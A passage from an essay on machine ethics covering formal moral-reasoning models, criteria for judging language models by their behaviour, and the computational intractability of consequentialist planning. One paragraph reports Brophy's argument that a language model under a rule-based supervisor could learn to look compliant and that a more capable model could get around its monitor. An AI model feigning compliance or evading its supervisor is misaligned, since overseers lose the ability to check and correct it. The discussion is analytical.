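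Bonnemains and colleagues regard ethics mainly as a process of thinking through each case, and they write a new description for each dilemma, so they could reply that they don't rely on a fixed list. But the model is flexible only because people write these descriptions, and a rescue robot in a collapsed building would have to write its own.

Brophy turns to language models, which can respond to details that nobody listed. Since we can't inspect their reasoning as we can inspect a rule, he proposes to judge them by their behaviour. His ten criteria include sensitivity to context and openness to correction. He accepts explanations that a model constructs after its decision if they give good reasons. Such explanations may be enough for a passenger who wants to know whether a self-driving bus behaved acceptably, but they are not enough for an engineer who has to find out why it behaved that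 way.

Brophy expects that having a rule-based program supervise a language model will fail to combine both advantages, because the model could learn to look compliant, and a much more capable model could get around its supervisor. This objection is strong against a program that only monitors a model's output, but weaker against a robot that can act only on conclusions a prover has derived from fixed premises. That design still needs a faithful translation of the situation into formal terms.

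### When there is too much to calculate

A perfect description would not be enough if the machine could not finish its calculations. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke examines how the computation required grows as moral problems get larger. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and intractable if the number grows faster, for example by doubling with each additional item.

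Suppose a consequentialist machine can look up the value of any outcome instantly. Choosing the best single action is then easy, because the machine checks each action once. But actions can interact. Two medicines may each help a patient and yet be dangerous together, so the machine also has to check combinations. With n actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 of them. If the order matters too, as when a robot must evacuate a lift before it cuts the power, the number grows even faster:

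| Available actions | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

A computer that checked a billion possibilities per second would need about a second to check the combinations of 30 actions, but more than 20 million billion years to check the ordered plans.

Real machines also have to predict outcomes. Stenseke gives the example of a network of causes for a runaway trolley, in which a public holiday may affect how many operators are at work, and their stress may affect whether the trolley gets loose. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method works for all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard. If the machine sees only part of its surroundings and plans without a final deadline, finding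 the best policy is undecidable, like determining whether a first-order formula has a proof.

Following rules can take much less computation. A machine that has stored the right action for every situation only needs to look it up, though the list may need a huge amount of memory. Stenseke cites results by Lindner and others on judging whole plans. Checking a plan against a deontological principle takes time proportional to its size, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, as is finding a plan that satisfies all the hospital robot's values. Checking a plan against principles about avoiding harm is also intractable in general, though probably easier than the utilitarian check.

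The saving is smaller than it looks, because somebody has to do the difficult work beforehand. A rule such as "do not harm others" takes little computation only once the machine can identify what would cause harm. A car mostly has to avoid collisions, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in almost endless ways. Rules that refer to other people's views also take more computation. A machine with two possible actions could check them against five of its own preferences in ten steps. Checking them against five preferences for each of eight billion people would take 80 billion steps, and the machine would also need data on all those preferences.

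Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He proposes that a theory meant to guide action should only require its followers to solve problems they can manage with the time, memory and knowledge they have. The proposal seems reasonable, but it doesn't specify how good an approximation has to be when lives are at stake.

These results concern the worst cases, and small problems can still be easy. With n decisions, the ONERA model's consequentialist framework compares at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten decisions. Most of the work is in finding the possible decisions and predicting their effects, and the model takes both as given. A machine that does this work itself will often have to stop early. It should then report that its plan is the best of those it checked, since an unchecked plan may be better.
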